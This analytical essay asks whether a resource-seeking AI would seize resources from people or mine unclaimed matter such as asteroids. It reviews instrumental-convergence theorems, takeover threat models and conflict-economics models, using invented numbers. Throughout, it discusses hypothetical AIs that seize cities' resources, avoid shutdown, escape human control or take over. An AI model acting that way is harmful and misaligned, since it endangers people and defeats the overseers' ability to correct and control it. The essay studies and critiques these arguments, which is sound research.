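# Would a resource-seeking AI find it cheaper to take from people or to use unclaimed matter?

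## The choice and the terms needed to describe it

Many arguments that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could endanger humanity claim that an AI with almost any goal would do better with more matter and energy, that people hold some of both, and that the AI would therefore take it from them. The last step depends on how hard the taking would be as well as on what the AI wants, because people resist when someone takes what they own, and most of the matter and sunlight in the solar system has no owner. Writers on AI risk disagree about whether an AI that wanted more would find it cheaper to take from people or to develop unclaimed resources, and about whether it would then go on to use the other source too.

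Suppose an AI runs factories and wants more metal and electricity. There is ore under a city that has a power station, and there is ore in an asteroid, where sunlight could supply power. The AI could buy the city's ore and pay the residents to move. It could seize the ore, which means taking it by force, theft or threat, without an agreed payment. It could leave the residents where they are and tax them, which means demanding a share of the metal and electricity they produce. Or it could leave the city alone and mine the asteroid. It could also do several of these at once, such as buying electricity from the city while it builds its mine in space.

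Ore can lie under a city, as it does at Kiruna in northern Sweden, where the state-owned company LKAB mines iron from beneath the town. The ground is sinking, and LKAB is paying to move the town centre. By 2024 it had paid out 23 billion kronor for this and for a similar move at nearby Malmberget, and had set aside another 9.5 billion. It cannot give a final cost because it has chosen to mine deeper. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Swedish town pays a price for its mining success*, the company's mines in the area made a profit of 21 billion kronor in 2022, so the amount paid out by 2024 was little more than one year's profit.

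Kiruna also shows that selling to a buyer can be less than fully voluntary. One resident told The Christian Science Monitor that she had received less than the company promised for her flat, and added, "You can't argue with LKAB." The price can also leave out costs that fall on others. High North News reports that the municipality estimated the remaining cost of its own part of the move at about 1.1 billion kronor, or 50,000 per resident, and decided it could not manage the work, which LKAB is now taking over. Still, LKAB operates under Swedish law and a court can make it pay, whereas an AI stronger than any court would pay only when doing so suited it. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025), which models an AI choosing between trading and stealing, uses the term "statelessness" for the absence of a third party to enforce a bargain.

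### Three questions about the same ore

This choice raises three separate questions. The first is which source takes fewer resources per tonne to obtain, since an AI would go there first. The second is whether the AI would also use the other source, as a firm with a cheap mine will often open a more expensive one. That depends on what a city's ore would add once an asteroid mine is running. The third is whether the people in the city would come to harm, because an AI could want nothing they own and still ruin the place where they live.

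An AI could harm people as a side effect of gathering resources. Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, points out that an AI that enclosed the Sun to collect its energy would freeze life on Earth, even if it didn't need anyone's body for fuel. In a reply, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considers climate damage from the by-products of very fast industrial growth a more likely and more important danger. Choosing the asteroid would not remove this risk, because the first rockets and factories of a space programme have to come from Earth. An AI in a hurry might build many of them here before it needed anything else from the planet's surface.

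### Average and marginal cost

Some invented numbers help to keep the first two questions apart. Suppose that reaching the asteroid and building a mine there takes 1,000 units of effort, and that digging up each tonne of metal then takes 1 unit. The city sits on 100 tonnes of metal. Overcoming its residents takes 300 units, and digging there also takes 1 unit a tonne. The units measure whatever the AI has to give up, whether money, machines or time.

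Average cost is the total cost divided by the number of tonnes. For the city, it is 400 divided by 100, or 4 per tonne. For the asteroid, it depends on how many tonnes the AI wants.

| Tonnes from the asteroid | Total cost | Average cost per tonne | Cost of one more tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,100 | 11 | 1 |
| 333 | 1,333 | 4 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 2 | 1 |

An AI that wants only 100 tonnes does much better in the city, but one that wants 1,000 has to go to the asteroid because the city does not hold that much. Once it has built the mine, its choice depends on the marginal cost, the cost of one more tonne, which is now 1 unit at the asteroid. Another 100 tonnes takes 100 units from the asteroid and 400 from the city. If the AI has a limited number of machines, attacking the city wastes them, because the effort that wins 100 tonnes there would bring up 400 from the asteroid.

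Now suppose the asteroid runs out, or the mine cannot grow any faster this year, and each tonne is worth 10 units to the AI. The city's ore is then worth 1,000 units, and the AI spends 400 to get it. It gains 600, even though metal from the city takes twice as much effort on average as metal from the asteroid, so the easier supply in space does not guarantee that the AI leaves the city alone. If the same effort would earn more somewhere else, however, the AI may still leave the city alone when the ore is worth more than the fight. Much of the disagreement on this subject is about whether an AI would have such a better option, and for how long.

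The 300 units needed to overcome the residents depend on the power gap, which is how much more effective one side's effort is than the other's in a conflict. If the AI's effort against the residents became ten times as effective, the 300 would fall to 30 and the city's ore would take 1.3 units a tonne. That is below the asteroid's average of 2 but still above its marginal cost of 1. An AI that had become so much better at fighting would presumably also be better at mining asteroids, so the 1,000 units would shrink too, and the outcome depends on which falls faster. The example also assumes that digging requires the same effort in both places. This probably favors the asteroid, at least early on, since the city already has roads, power lines and a large stock of refined metal.

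### What kind of AI, and what it would be seeking

A resource-seeking AI is one that acts to gain matter, energy, computing power or money because these help it achieve its goals, whatever they are. It need not be hostile or value wealth for its own sake. An AI that proves theorems and one that makes steel could both be resource-seeking, because both could use more electricity.

The reason to expect many AIs to be like this is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would share some intermediate ones, such as gaining resources and staying in operation. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, explains that the claim is appealing because it would let someone who knew nothing about an agent's final goals predict something about what it would seek along the way. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*,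 separates three versions of the claim. The weakest is that certain things, including power, would help with a wide range of goals. A stronger one is that a wide range of agents would in fact pursue those things. The strongest is that such agents would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad remarks that money would help with many of his own goals, but that this does not mean he would rob a bank if he could get away with it. In the case of the city, the weakest version implies only that the ore is useful.

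Much of the debate concerns superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every task, because it would be much more powerful than people. The debate also concerns takeover, in which AI systems gain effectively all power against the will of the people who built them. An AI could seize something without taking over, for example by robbing one city. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, excludes from takeover any power that AIs acquire through deals with people, provided the AIs largely honor those deals. By that definition, an AI that bought a whole country on those terms would not have taken over, even though it would be very rich and powerful.

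The answer also depends heavily on whether the AI makes the choice before or after a takeover. An AI that has already taken over, perhaps to keep its makers from switching it off, has already spent most of the effort needed to overcome resistance. The 300 units are spent, so getting the ore under the city takes little more effort than digging it up. Redwood Research makes a related distinction between deaths that help AIs win or hold power, deaths from the industrial expansion that follows, and deaths that an AI wants for their own sake. Only the first kind depends directly on how hard people are to defeat.

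### Whose claims count

Unclaimed matter is matter and energy that no one holds or would defend, such as an asteroid or the sunlight that misses Earth. What counts as unclaimed can depend on whether we go by the law or by who would defend it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on how governments might prepare for very fast AI progress, lists restrictions they could still place on resources beyond Earth, from an outright ban on owning or using them, through a requirement for United Nations approval, to widely endorsed norms. If states agreed on a ban, an AI that obeyed it could not mine the asteroid and might buy the ore under the city instead. An AI that cared only about who could stop it would go on mining the asteroid unless those states could reach it there or punish it on Earth.

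People can also lose what they hold when a taker refuses to recognise their claim. Settlers have often called land empty while other people were living on it. Those people held the land by any ordinary standard, but their claim restrained the settlers only to the extent that the settlers respected it or feared the consequences of ignoring it. An AI that respected ownership would treat a village with no army as claimed, but one that counted only armed resistance might treat the village much as it treated the asteroid.

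### Two opposed views

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky attributes the more hopeful view to "e/accs", or effective accelerationists, who want AI to be developed as fast as possible. In his account, they believe the solar system is so large that superintelligences would have no use for what is on Earth, so people would be safe. Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for many years, holds that an AI with no concern for people would not give up even a very small gain for their sake. Soares likewise argues that an AI does not have to choose between the energy in living things and the energy in the Sun, because "it can just harvest both".

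### What each kind of evidence can show

Nobody can observe a superintelligence choosing between taking resources from people and using unclaimed matter, so all the evidence is indirect and easy to apply too broadly. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that evidence for one step on a path to catastrophe does not automatically support the whole path. For example, a proof that resources are useful is not evidence about how hard it would be to take them from people.

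Formal arguments start with assumptions about an agent and prove what follows. They can show that more options or more power would help with most goals, given a stated way of counting goals, but they show much less about cost. Tarsney leaves for later work what risks an AI would have to run to gain power over humanity, and when seeking power for oneself means taking it from others. In the case of the city, those two issues are nearly the whole question.

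Economic models include costs. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* models an AI that is acquisitive, indifferent to human interests and stronger than people, and derives when it would still trade, or take only part of what people make. Such a model can identify the conditions that change the AI's choice, such as whether people can flee, but not what resistance would really cost, because the modeller picks that number, much as the 300 above was picked arbitrarily.

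Estimates of physical quantities are more reliable. Simple geometry gives the share of the Sun's light that falls on Earth, for example, but how much an AI would mind losing that share depends on its goals and patience.

History shows what taking from others actually required, including things a modeller might forget, such as holding a territory after winning it. But the takers were humans who needed farmland and labour, their strength was usually much closer to their victims' than a superintelligence's would be, and none of them could mine an asteroid instead. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) collects historical reference classes, which are sets of past cases that might serve as a first guide to the odds, but grants that AI with superhuman general abilities is in a real sense unprecedented. Past cases can suggest a starting estimate, but they give little help with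 a power gap wider than any on record.

In a preventive attack, one party strikes now to stop another from becoming a threat later. The motive is fear of a future rival rather than a desire for resources, and the record of such attacks can show that this fear sometimes outweighs the losses a war would bring. But a list of attacks cannot show how often governments that consider a preventive attack carry it out, because the occasions when they decided against one are harder to count.

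Experiments are the only source of evidence about actual AI systems. A researcher can let a model take from others or produce for itself, vary how much the model must give up for each option, and see what it does. But the stakes are small, the researcher sets these amounts, and a result from one model may not carry over to the next.

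## Formal arguments that most goals favour acquiring resources

Researchers argued informally that AIs would seek resources before anyone proved theorems about it. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that an AI with a harmless goal could still do harm, because advanced systems of any design would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers prevented it. In a 2008 lecture on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a chess-playing robot. He said that because space, time, matter and energy help with almost any goal, even this robot would try to steal resources, and "you do not particularly a priori care about who you hurt" in getting them. Such indifference removes a reason to spare people, but it is no reason to prefer their property to unclaimed resources. The robot would presumably still take unguarded resources before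 guarded ones.

Most later writers use the form of the argument that the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He pointed out that an agent could open up much of the observable universe by building and launching a single working space probe that could copy itself. Because this would take so few resources, expansion would be worthwhile even for an agent that gained little from it. An agent whose only goal was to make 32 paperclips might keep acquiring resources to recheck its count, provided that it gave up nothing that mattered to it and had nothing better to do.

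The resources that are easy to acquire in this argument are unclaimed, since Bostrom assumes that no intelligent beings live in the regions the probes reach. He mentions people at the end, in a footnote: "Human beings might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources." Bostrom also accepts that acquiring more may not be worth the effort for agents that lack the technology to do it easily, or that have rivals of similar strength. In his example of an AI that wants to calculate more digits of pi, the AI attacks humanity if it expects to get more digits by destroying people than by continuing to cooperate with them.

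### A world divided into regions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, built a model to test the idea that a powerful AI might ignore people because it has no interest in them. The model's world is divided into regions, each in some state. At every step the agent assigns resources from a shared pool to each region, and the resources it assigns determine which actions it can take there. An action changes the region's state and returns resources, which may be more or less than the agent put in. The agent scores each region at the end, and it chooses the plan that gives the highest total score.

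Suppose people live in one of these regions and the agent is indifferent to it, meaning that the agent gives the region the same score whatever happens there. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that if resources from the people's region would let the agent reach a higher total score in the other regions than it could without using anything from there, and it can get those resources through what they call a "cheap lunch", then every optimal plan includes drawing new resources from the people's region. An agent that cares a little about the people, so that its best and worst scores for their region differ by *d*, still draws on the region whenever doing so raises its total elsewhere by more than *d*.

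The paper illustrates this with a toy world in which each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and releases one unit of energy, or use one unit to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. Suppose it cares about a region of four 0s and is indifferent to another region of four bits, where people live. Using only its own region, it has to burn two bits to get enough energy to change the other two, and ends with two 1s. If it burns the people's four bits instead, it can turn all four of its own into 1s.

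Nobody resists in this toy world, but we could easily model resistance by making the agent lose some energy for each of the people's bits that it burns.

| Energy lost to resistance, per bit | Net energy from the people's four bits | Most 1s the agent can get | Does it burn their bits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3 | Yes |
| 1.5 | −2 | 2 | No |

The agent still burns everything the people have when their resistance wastes half the energy, because it ends up better off than it would be without them. It leaves them alone if resistance would waste more energy than the bits contain, though it cares no more about them than before.

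The theorem therefore depends on the definition of a cheap lunch. Every action in it has to return at least what the agent put in, and at least one has to yield something new. An AI that sent ten machines into a city and got back nine, along with a year's supply of fuel, would not have had a cheap lunch, however much it valued the fuel. It might still attack, because the model's agent does whatever gives the highest total, but the theorem does not imply that it would. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give solar panels as an example of a cheap lunch, since they take energy to make and return it later, so the definition is evidently meant to cover projects that eventually recover what was put into them. A war could do that too if the winner captured more than it lost, but that depends on how the fighting went, which the model leaves open.

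A second, less discussed condition is that the cheap lunch may use only resources that the agent's plan for the other regions leaves idle. If every machine the AI sends against the city could have been mining an asteroid instead, the theorem does not apply, and the AI has to compare what the machines would bring in from each place. The theorem also doesn't distinguish between ways of getting resources. Buying electricity from the city would count as drawing new resources from it, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect their agent to trade as long as trade brings in more than force.

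They doubt that this would protect people from a much stronger AI. They argue, as Soares did again in 2023, that an AI could use Earth as well as space, so it would leave Earth alone only if stripping it would use up more resources than it yielded. They consider this unlikely. A square metre of land receives around 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and living matter holds another 100 million joules per square metre on average, about ten days' worth of sunlight. They add that humans have readily extracted a surplus from the biosphere. But these points leave out resistance. Most of what humans harvest does not organise a defence, but people would, at least until the AI had become so strong that their efforts hardly mattered.

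### Keeping options open

A different kind of theorem starts from a count of possible goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, studied agents that move between states and collect a reward for each state they visit. They asked which moves would be best for most of the rewards that such an agent might have. A small decision tree shows the idea:

```
start --+-- shut down ------> A: off for good
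        |
        +-- stay on --+-----> B: mine the asteroid
                      |
                      +-----> C: seize the city's ore
```

Suppose an agent values three outcomes at 3, 2 and 1, but we don't know which outcome has which value. There are six possible arrangements, each describing a different possible agent. Outcome A, which results from shutting down, is best for two of the six, so those two should shut down and the other four should stay on. If staying on could lead to nine outcomes instead of two, shutting down would be best for only one possible agent in ten.

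Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose the outcomes open to an agent after one move include a relabelled copy of those open after another. Then, for any set of rewards, at least as many ways of arranging them among the states favour the first move as favour the second. "Most" here means only "at least as many", so it includes ties.

Turner and colleagues also define the power of a state as how well the agent could do from there, averaged over possible goals. If the value of each outcome is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, outcome A gives a power of one half, because the agent has no other outcome to choose. Staying on gives two thirds, the average of the larger of two random values, because the agent can choose the better of two outcomes. The move that leads to more power is usually the better one, but they also describe an environment in which seeking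 power is the worse move for most goals.

Four of the six agents in the tree stay on, but two of them then mine the asteroid and two seize the city's ore, so the count gives no more reason to expect taking from people than mining the asteroid. Such a count can even favour restraint. Turner and colleagues note that a robot moving through a room would tend not to break a vase straight away, because a broken vase leaves it with fewer options. Destroying a city also closes off options, such as buying from the city later, although an agent that had settled on a better use for the ore might no longer value those options.

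Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". They present this as an extrapolation and say that researchers do not yet formally understand whether, when or why seeking power would lead an agent to disempower others.

Their result about shutdown also assumes that the agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited future. A temporary loss doesn't affect that average, so even a century of war would leave it unchanged if the agent could still reach the same outcomes afterwards. The more impatient an AI is, the less this assumption fits it. For an impatient AI, a long war would count against seizing the city's ore, just as a long voyage would count against using the asteroid.

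### Useful to have, worth pursuing

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow also separates what would be useful to have from what an agent would pursue, but unlike Thorstad, Gallow does so because pursuing something useful may not be worthwhile. Being a billionaire might help Gallow in many ways, but Gallow does not try to become one, because the money is not worth the time and the attempt would probably fail. Similarly, an AI that only wanted to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to hoard resources first, because that would delay the delivery.

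Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent with randomly chosen desires to see what follows from rationality alone. For any two actions with different expected results, infinitely many possible desires favour each one. Gallow finds that such an agent would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires and give it more choices later, but finds no such tendency towards acquiring resources. The preference for leaving less to chance might count against a war with an uncertain outcome, but it might count just as much against building the first asteroid mine.

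One reply is that Gallow's result depends on which decisions the agent faces. Resources are useful because of what an agent can do with them later, so a fair test has to include both actions that bring in resources and later actions that need them. The model of Benson-Tilsen and Soares includes both, and in it the tendency to acquire resources appears whenever they are easy enough to get. *The Veto Variable* (2026) gives a different reply that makes no assumption about how likely each goal is. It starts from premises about an agent's continued existence and treats people's ability to override the agent as a disadvantage to it whatever its goal. If this is right, many AIs would have a reason to escape human control, but that wouldn't give them a reason to want the city's ore, and an AI on a distant asteroid might already be beyond people's reach.

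Gallow also considers the reply that a superintelligence could gain resources at little cost. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so nobody can say the costs are low without knowing what the agent wants. This seems right about costs such as boredom or guilt, but less so about machines lost in a battle. If machines are useful for almost any goal, losing them sets back almost any goal. The argument that most AIs would want resources therefore also implies that most would want to avoid wasting them in a fight.

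Thorstad objects to counting goals at all. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent can move around counting sheep but can never leave. If outcome A in the tree became ten such states, they would make up ten of the twelve outcomes, and by the same count most agents would choose to go there. It would follow that we could make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. A defender of the theorem might reply that an intelligent agent would see that the ten states hardly differ. Thorstad has some sympathy with this, but points out that if ten similar states count as one, we can no longer predict much about what the agent will do from the number of states on each side.

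Thorstad also doubts that an agent could easily have had a rearranged goal. He would rather help an old woman across the street than rob her. Swapping the values of those two outcomes describes someone who would rather rob her, and if blackmail and murder are added to the options, most rearrangements favour a crime. This does not make it likely that Thorstad would have become a criminal, and he thinks training could shape an AI's goals in a similar way. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify good goals, but they suspect that goals with no incentive for harmful power-seeking may be hard to specify. Counting rearrangements cannot settle how well training works, because that is an empirical question.

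These objections are weaker against the model with regions. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorem applies to any one agent that meets its conditions, so it doesn't depend on counting goals. A second power station also lets an agent do more however we label the states. But Thorstad's criticism does show that we need to know whether a particular AI, with the goals it acquired in training, would meet the theorem's conditions.

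### How much an agent would risk

Tarsney defends part of the original claim. He measures power by the range of results an agent can bring about, including results it can only make more or less likely. If one position offers everything that another does and a little more in every direction, then any agent that follows its goals consistently and cares at all how things turn out will prefer the first and accept at least a small risk to get there. Tarsney suggests money, energy and computing power come close to having this effect, though he admits this is an idealisation.

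Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can then rank all of them in a way that predicts what agents with unknown goals will do. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/4, with a 1/12 chance for each of the others. An agent that wants only to avoid one outcome should take the first option, which removes the risk completely. An agent that wants only to achieve one outcome should take the second, because it gives a 1/4 chance instead of 1/9. Neither option gives more power regardless of the agent's goal.

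How easily an agent is pleased affects how much it would risk in a fight. Suppose an AI expects a value of *S* if it leaves the city alone, *W* if it seizes the ore, and nothing if it attacks and loses. It gains by attacking only if its chance of losing is below (*W* − *S*) / *W*. The values in this table are invented.

| Agent | Value if it leaves the city alone | Value if it attacks and wins | Highest chance of losing it would accept |
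|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to please, no asteroid | 0.10 | 0.50 | 80% |
| Hard to please, with an asteroid mine | 0.45 | 0.50 | 10% |
| Easy to please, no asteroid | 0.90 | 0.95 | about 5% |

The general argument establishes only that all three agents would be better off with the city's ore if they could get it without giving anything up. They differ greatly in how much they would risk for it. Having an asteroid mine makes the hard-to-please agent much more cautious, because it has more to lose and less to gain.

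Tarsney thinks the general argument is most informative about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most agents would find this tempting, unless they already expected to do very well without it or the drawbacks of seeking it were very large. He thinks the argument may be of little use for predicting behaviour in a world of many competing powers, where nobody can hope for so much power and seeking it is dangerous.

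An agent can also gain power without taking it from anyone. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all want the same toppings. Each would give way if another asked for something else, so each has complete power over the order without reducing anyone else's. Once people want different things and refuse to give way, one person's power limits another's. An AI and a city cannot both use the same tonne of ore, but an AI that mines an asteroid leaves the city with as much ore as it had before.

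The theorems don't show how likely the AI would be to lose a fight, how much it would lose even if it won, or how much the ore would add to what it could get elsewhere. They also don't show whether the resources needed for fighting would fall faster than those needed for mining as the AI grew stronger.

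## Models of fighting over resources and the effect of a power gap

Economists have traditionally studied people who produce and trade. The economics of conflict studies people who can also take what others have produced and who put effort into guarding their own goods. Trygve Haavelmo modelled the choice between producing and taking in 1954, but his model had little influence, as Garfinkel and Skaperdas recount in *Economics of Conflict* (2006). The field grew only from about 1990, led by Jack Hirshleifer and Herschel Grossman. In many of these models, each side has a limited amount of effort, and whatever it uses for weapons it cannot use for production. This lets us calculate how much the stronger side gives up to win, which the formal arguments left out.

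The central part of such a model is a contest function, a formula for how much each side wins given what both sides spend. A common one is:

```
p = θx / (θx + y)
```

The attacker spends *x*, the defender spends *y*, and *p* is the share of the prize *V* that goes to the attacker. The power gap is θ. If both sides spend the same amount, an attacker with θ = 3 wins three quarters of the prize. For an attacker that doesn't mind risk, *p* can also be its chance of winning the whole prize. Grossman and Kim used a formula of this kind in 1995 to distinguish attack from defence. Defenders usually have the advantage, which would put θ below 1 for two armies of equal skill.

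One way to justify the formula is to assume that luck multiplies each side's effective effort by a random factor, and that the side with the larger result wins. For one standard kind of randomness, the attacker's chance of winning is then exactly *p*. But Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no attempt to estimate such a formula from real conflicts, so the examples below use invented numbers to illustrate how the quantities affect one another.

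### The cost of each unit won

Suppose people hold *V* = 100 units of metal and put *y* = 25 units of effort into defending it, whatever the attacker does. Each unit of metal is worth one unit of effort to the AI. Every extra unit of effort wins less metal than the one before, so the AI does best to add effort until the last unit wins one unit of metal. Its best total effort is then √(*Vy*/θ) − *y*/θ, and its average effort per unit of metal won is √(*y*/(θ*V*)).

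| Power gap (θ) | AI's best spending | Metal won | Average cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 or less | 0 | 0 | No attack |
| 1 | 25 | 50 | 0.5 |
| 6.25 | 16 | 80 | 0.2 |
| 25 | 9 | 90 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 4.75 | 95 | 0.05 |

If obtaining unclaimed metal takes 0.2 units of effort per unit, seizing metal takes less effort on average once θ is above 6.25. The average effort per seized unit is inversely proportional to the square root of θ, so the AI has to become four times as effective at fighting to halve it.

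As with the ore under the city, though, an AI that got better at fighting would probably get better at mining too. If mining improved just as quickly, unclaimed metal would cost 0.2/θ. At θ = 100, that would be 0.002, compared with 0.05 for seizure. Unclaimed metal would be cheaper at every power gap at which the AI would attack.

### An AI that uses both sources

An AI that can mine an asteroid would put less effort into fighting than the table shows. If mining each unit of metal takes 0.2 units of effort, one unit of effort yields five units of metal, so the AI should stop fighting once another unit of effort would win fewer than five from the people.

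But the AI might also start fighting sooner, because its first units of effort win the most metal. Against defenders who put in 25 units, its initial return is 4θ units of metal per unit of effort. That exceeds the asteroid's return of 5 once θ is above 1.25, well below the 6.25 at which the average effort per unit of metal is the same for both.

| Power gap (θ) | Metal seized, no other source | Metal seized, with an asteroid at 0.2 per unit |
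|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0 |
| 6.25 | 80 | 55 |
| 100 | 95 | 89 |

Access to the asteroid protects people completely when the two sides are equally strong, but hardly at all when the AI is a hundred times as effective. If mining improves as much as fighting does, the asteroid's rate becomes 5θ, which always exceeds 4θ, so the AI never attacks. These results assume that the AI can put as much effort as it wants into the asteroid without making it less productive. If the AI had to wait for its mine to grow, it would have spare effort to use on attacking the city.

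The low starting point of 1.25 also depends on the formula letting even a tiny attack win something. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, considers formulas that raise each side's spending to a power *m*, which measures how decisive the larger effort is. With θ = 1 and *m* = 1, an attacker that spends 5 against 25 wins a sixth of the prize. With *m* = 3, it wins less than 1%. When fights are this decisive, a small raid is a waste, and the AI has to choose between a serious attack and none.

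### Defenders who respond

People would adjust their spending to what they faced rather than always spend 25. In the lecture notes *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power*, each side chooses the spending that is its best reply to the other's. If both value the prize equally, they end up spending the same amount, θ*V*/(1 + θ)². When *V* is 100, each side spends 25 if θ is 1, 16 if θ is 4, and just under 1 if θ is 100.

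The attacker's average cost is now 1/(1 + θ), which falls below 0.2 when θ is above 4 instead of 6.25. Seizure costs less because defenders who expect to lose put less into fighting. The attacker also never stays away entirely, because defenders facing a weak attacker now put less into defense.

But people under attack might be defending their lives, while the AI only wants their metal. *Asymmetries in Rent-Seeking* (Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues, 2013) reviews contests in which the sides differ both in strength and in how highly they value the prize. If the people value what they hold ten times as highly as the AI does, they spend ten times as much effort, and the AI spends less than 0.2 units of effort per unit seized only when θ is above 40. At θ = 40, the people spend 160 units of effort.

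They may not have 160 units. If 25 is all they can raise, they use all of it, and the threshold goes back to 6.25. The original example, with its fixed defence, therefore fits people who are already using all their resources to fight, since greater determination helps only people who have some left to commit.

### The paradox of power

Hirshleifer (1991), in *The Paradox of Power*, argued that the poorer side in a struggle often gains ground on the richer side, because it has good reason to put a larger share of its resources into fighting.

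Garfinkel and Skaperdas give a model in which the poorer side catches up completely. Two sides divide their resources between weapons and production, then fight over everything they have produced. If one side starts with 120 units and the other with 80, with *m* = 1 and no difference in skill, each puts 50 into weapons, which is 42% of the richer side's resources and 63% of the poorer side's. They produce 100 units between them, and each can expect to win 50, although both are worse off than if they had never armed. The poorer side puts a larger share of its resources into weapons because a share of its rival's large output is worth more to it than a little more output of its own.

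The paradox fails when the poorer side runs out of resources. In the lecture notes, two equally skilled nations fighting over an outside prize of 100 each spend 25 if both have that much, however rich one of them is. If the poorer nation has only 4, it spends all 4, while the richer one spends 16 and wins 80% of the prize. Hirshleifer found that the richer side also gains relative to the poorer one when conflict is decisive enough.

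These results are about differences in wealth. A superintelligence's advantage would probably come mainly from how well it used its resources, and the paradox does not protect a defender from that kind of advantage. When θ is 100 and both sides respond to each other, the attacker wins 99% of the prize while spending the same amount as the defender. The paradox is more relevant to an early AI that controlled large companies or a great deal of money but fought no better than human armies.

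Being good at production can also make an agent weaker in a fight. In Garfinkel and Skaperdas's model, if one side is four times as productive as the other but makes weapons no more easily, the less productive side builds twice as many weapons and has a two-thirds chance of winning. This is because making weapons takes effort away from production, and the more productive side gives up four times as much output for each weapon. They suggest that this helps explain why, for much of history, the richest people were often specialists in violence or had power over such specialists. An AI that was brilliant at mining but mediocre at warfare would be in the productive side's position and have a strong reason to stay out of fights, but an AI equally brilliant at both would not.

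### Damage, surrender and escape

Fighting also tends to destroy what the sides are fighting over. If half the metal is lost, the AI is fighting for 50 units instead of 100, and it needs a power gap of 12.5 instead of 6.25 before seizure costs less than 0.2 per unit. If 90% is lost, it needs a gap of 62.5. Ore would survive almost any battle, but a power station or chip factory might not, so an AI would have more reason to be careful when seizing those than when seizing ore. The residents could also threaten to wreck the power station themselves, but this would deter an AI only if it could neither stop them nor easily build another.

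Another problem is that peace is impossible under the formula. If neither side arms, either can take everything with a single soldier, so both arm. Hirshleifer's 1989 paper therefore compares this formula with one in which the outcome depends on the difference between the two sides' spending instead of the ratio, so a side that spends nothing still keeps something. In one of his examples, both sides value the prize at 100 and the outcome is not very sensitive to spending, so neither gains by arming and each keeps half. In another, one side values the prize at 400 and the other at 100. The first spends about 66, and the second spends nothing but still keeps about 7% of the prize.

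Hirshleifer thinks the difference formula fits conflicts in which the losers have places to hide and the victor has poor information and gets tired or distracted. The ratio formula fits a uniform battlefield where both sides have full information and weapons stay effective. An AI that could watch the whole planet and did not tire would make a war more like the second kind, and people who surrendered to it might keep less than people have usually kept when they surrendered to other people. In Hirshleifer's example, though, the side with less at stake gives up, and an early AI that could mine an asteroid instead might have less at stake than the residents of a city.

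### Deals that both sides prefer to war

Both sides lose the resources they spend on a fight, whoever wins. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why governments that know this don't avoid the war by agreeing beforehand on a settlement close to the result they expect. Powell (2006) calls this question the inefficiency puzzle.

Fearon imagines two people who can keep $100 if they agree on how to split it. If they fight over it instead, each pays $20 and has an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $30 on average to each ($50 minus $20), so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. More generally, if side A would win a war with probability *p*, and the war would cost A and B fractions *a* and *b* of the prize, both prefer any deal that gives A a share between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*. The width of this bargaining range is the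 combined cost of the war, so a more destructive war leaves more deals that both sides would prefer to fighting.

The argument assumes that neither side likes gambling for its own sake and that they can divide the prize. Electricity and ore are easy to divide. When something is hard to split, one side can often buy it from the other, as the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia.

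Fearon measures the costs of fighting relative to what a side stands to gain, so having another source of resources can make fighting less worthwhile. If an AI could get $100 worth of metal from an asteroid for $20, winning the same amount from people would save it only $20. An even chance of saving $20 is worth $10, and the fight costs $20, so the AI would rather go without the people's metal than fight for it.

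### Why rational sides might still fight

Fearon's bargaining range can disappear when the sides disagree about who would win. If both people in the example feel certain of victory, each values the fight at $80, and no split of the $100 can satisfy both. The range disappears once each person puts their own chances above 70%. They could resolve the disagreement by sharing what they know, but each has a reason to hide information or exaggerate. A government that reveals its war plan makes the plan less likely to work, and one that claims to be strong may be bluffing.

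Fearon's example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders thought they were almost certain to win and refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria. The Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had about a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and its leaders knew better than any European government how good their largely untested army had become.

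War is possible even when both sides agree on the odds of winning. Suppose A has an even chance of winning $100 at a cost of $20, as before, but doesn't know how much a war would cost B. B's cost is either $5 or $40, with equal probability. If it is $5, B will give up to $55 to avoid fighting. If it is $40, B will give up to $90. A can ask for $55 and be sure of getting it. If A asks for $90 instead, it has an even chance of getting $90 or a war worth $30 to it, for an average of $60. A therefore does better on average by asking for $90, even though this leads to war half the time.

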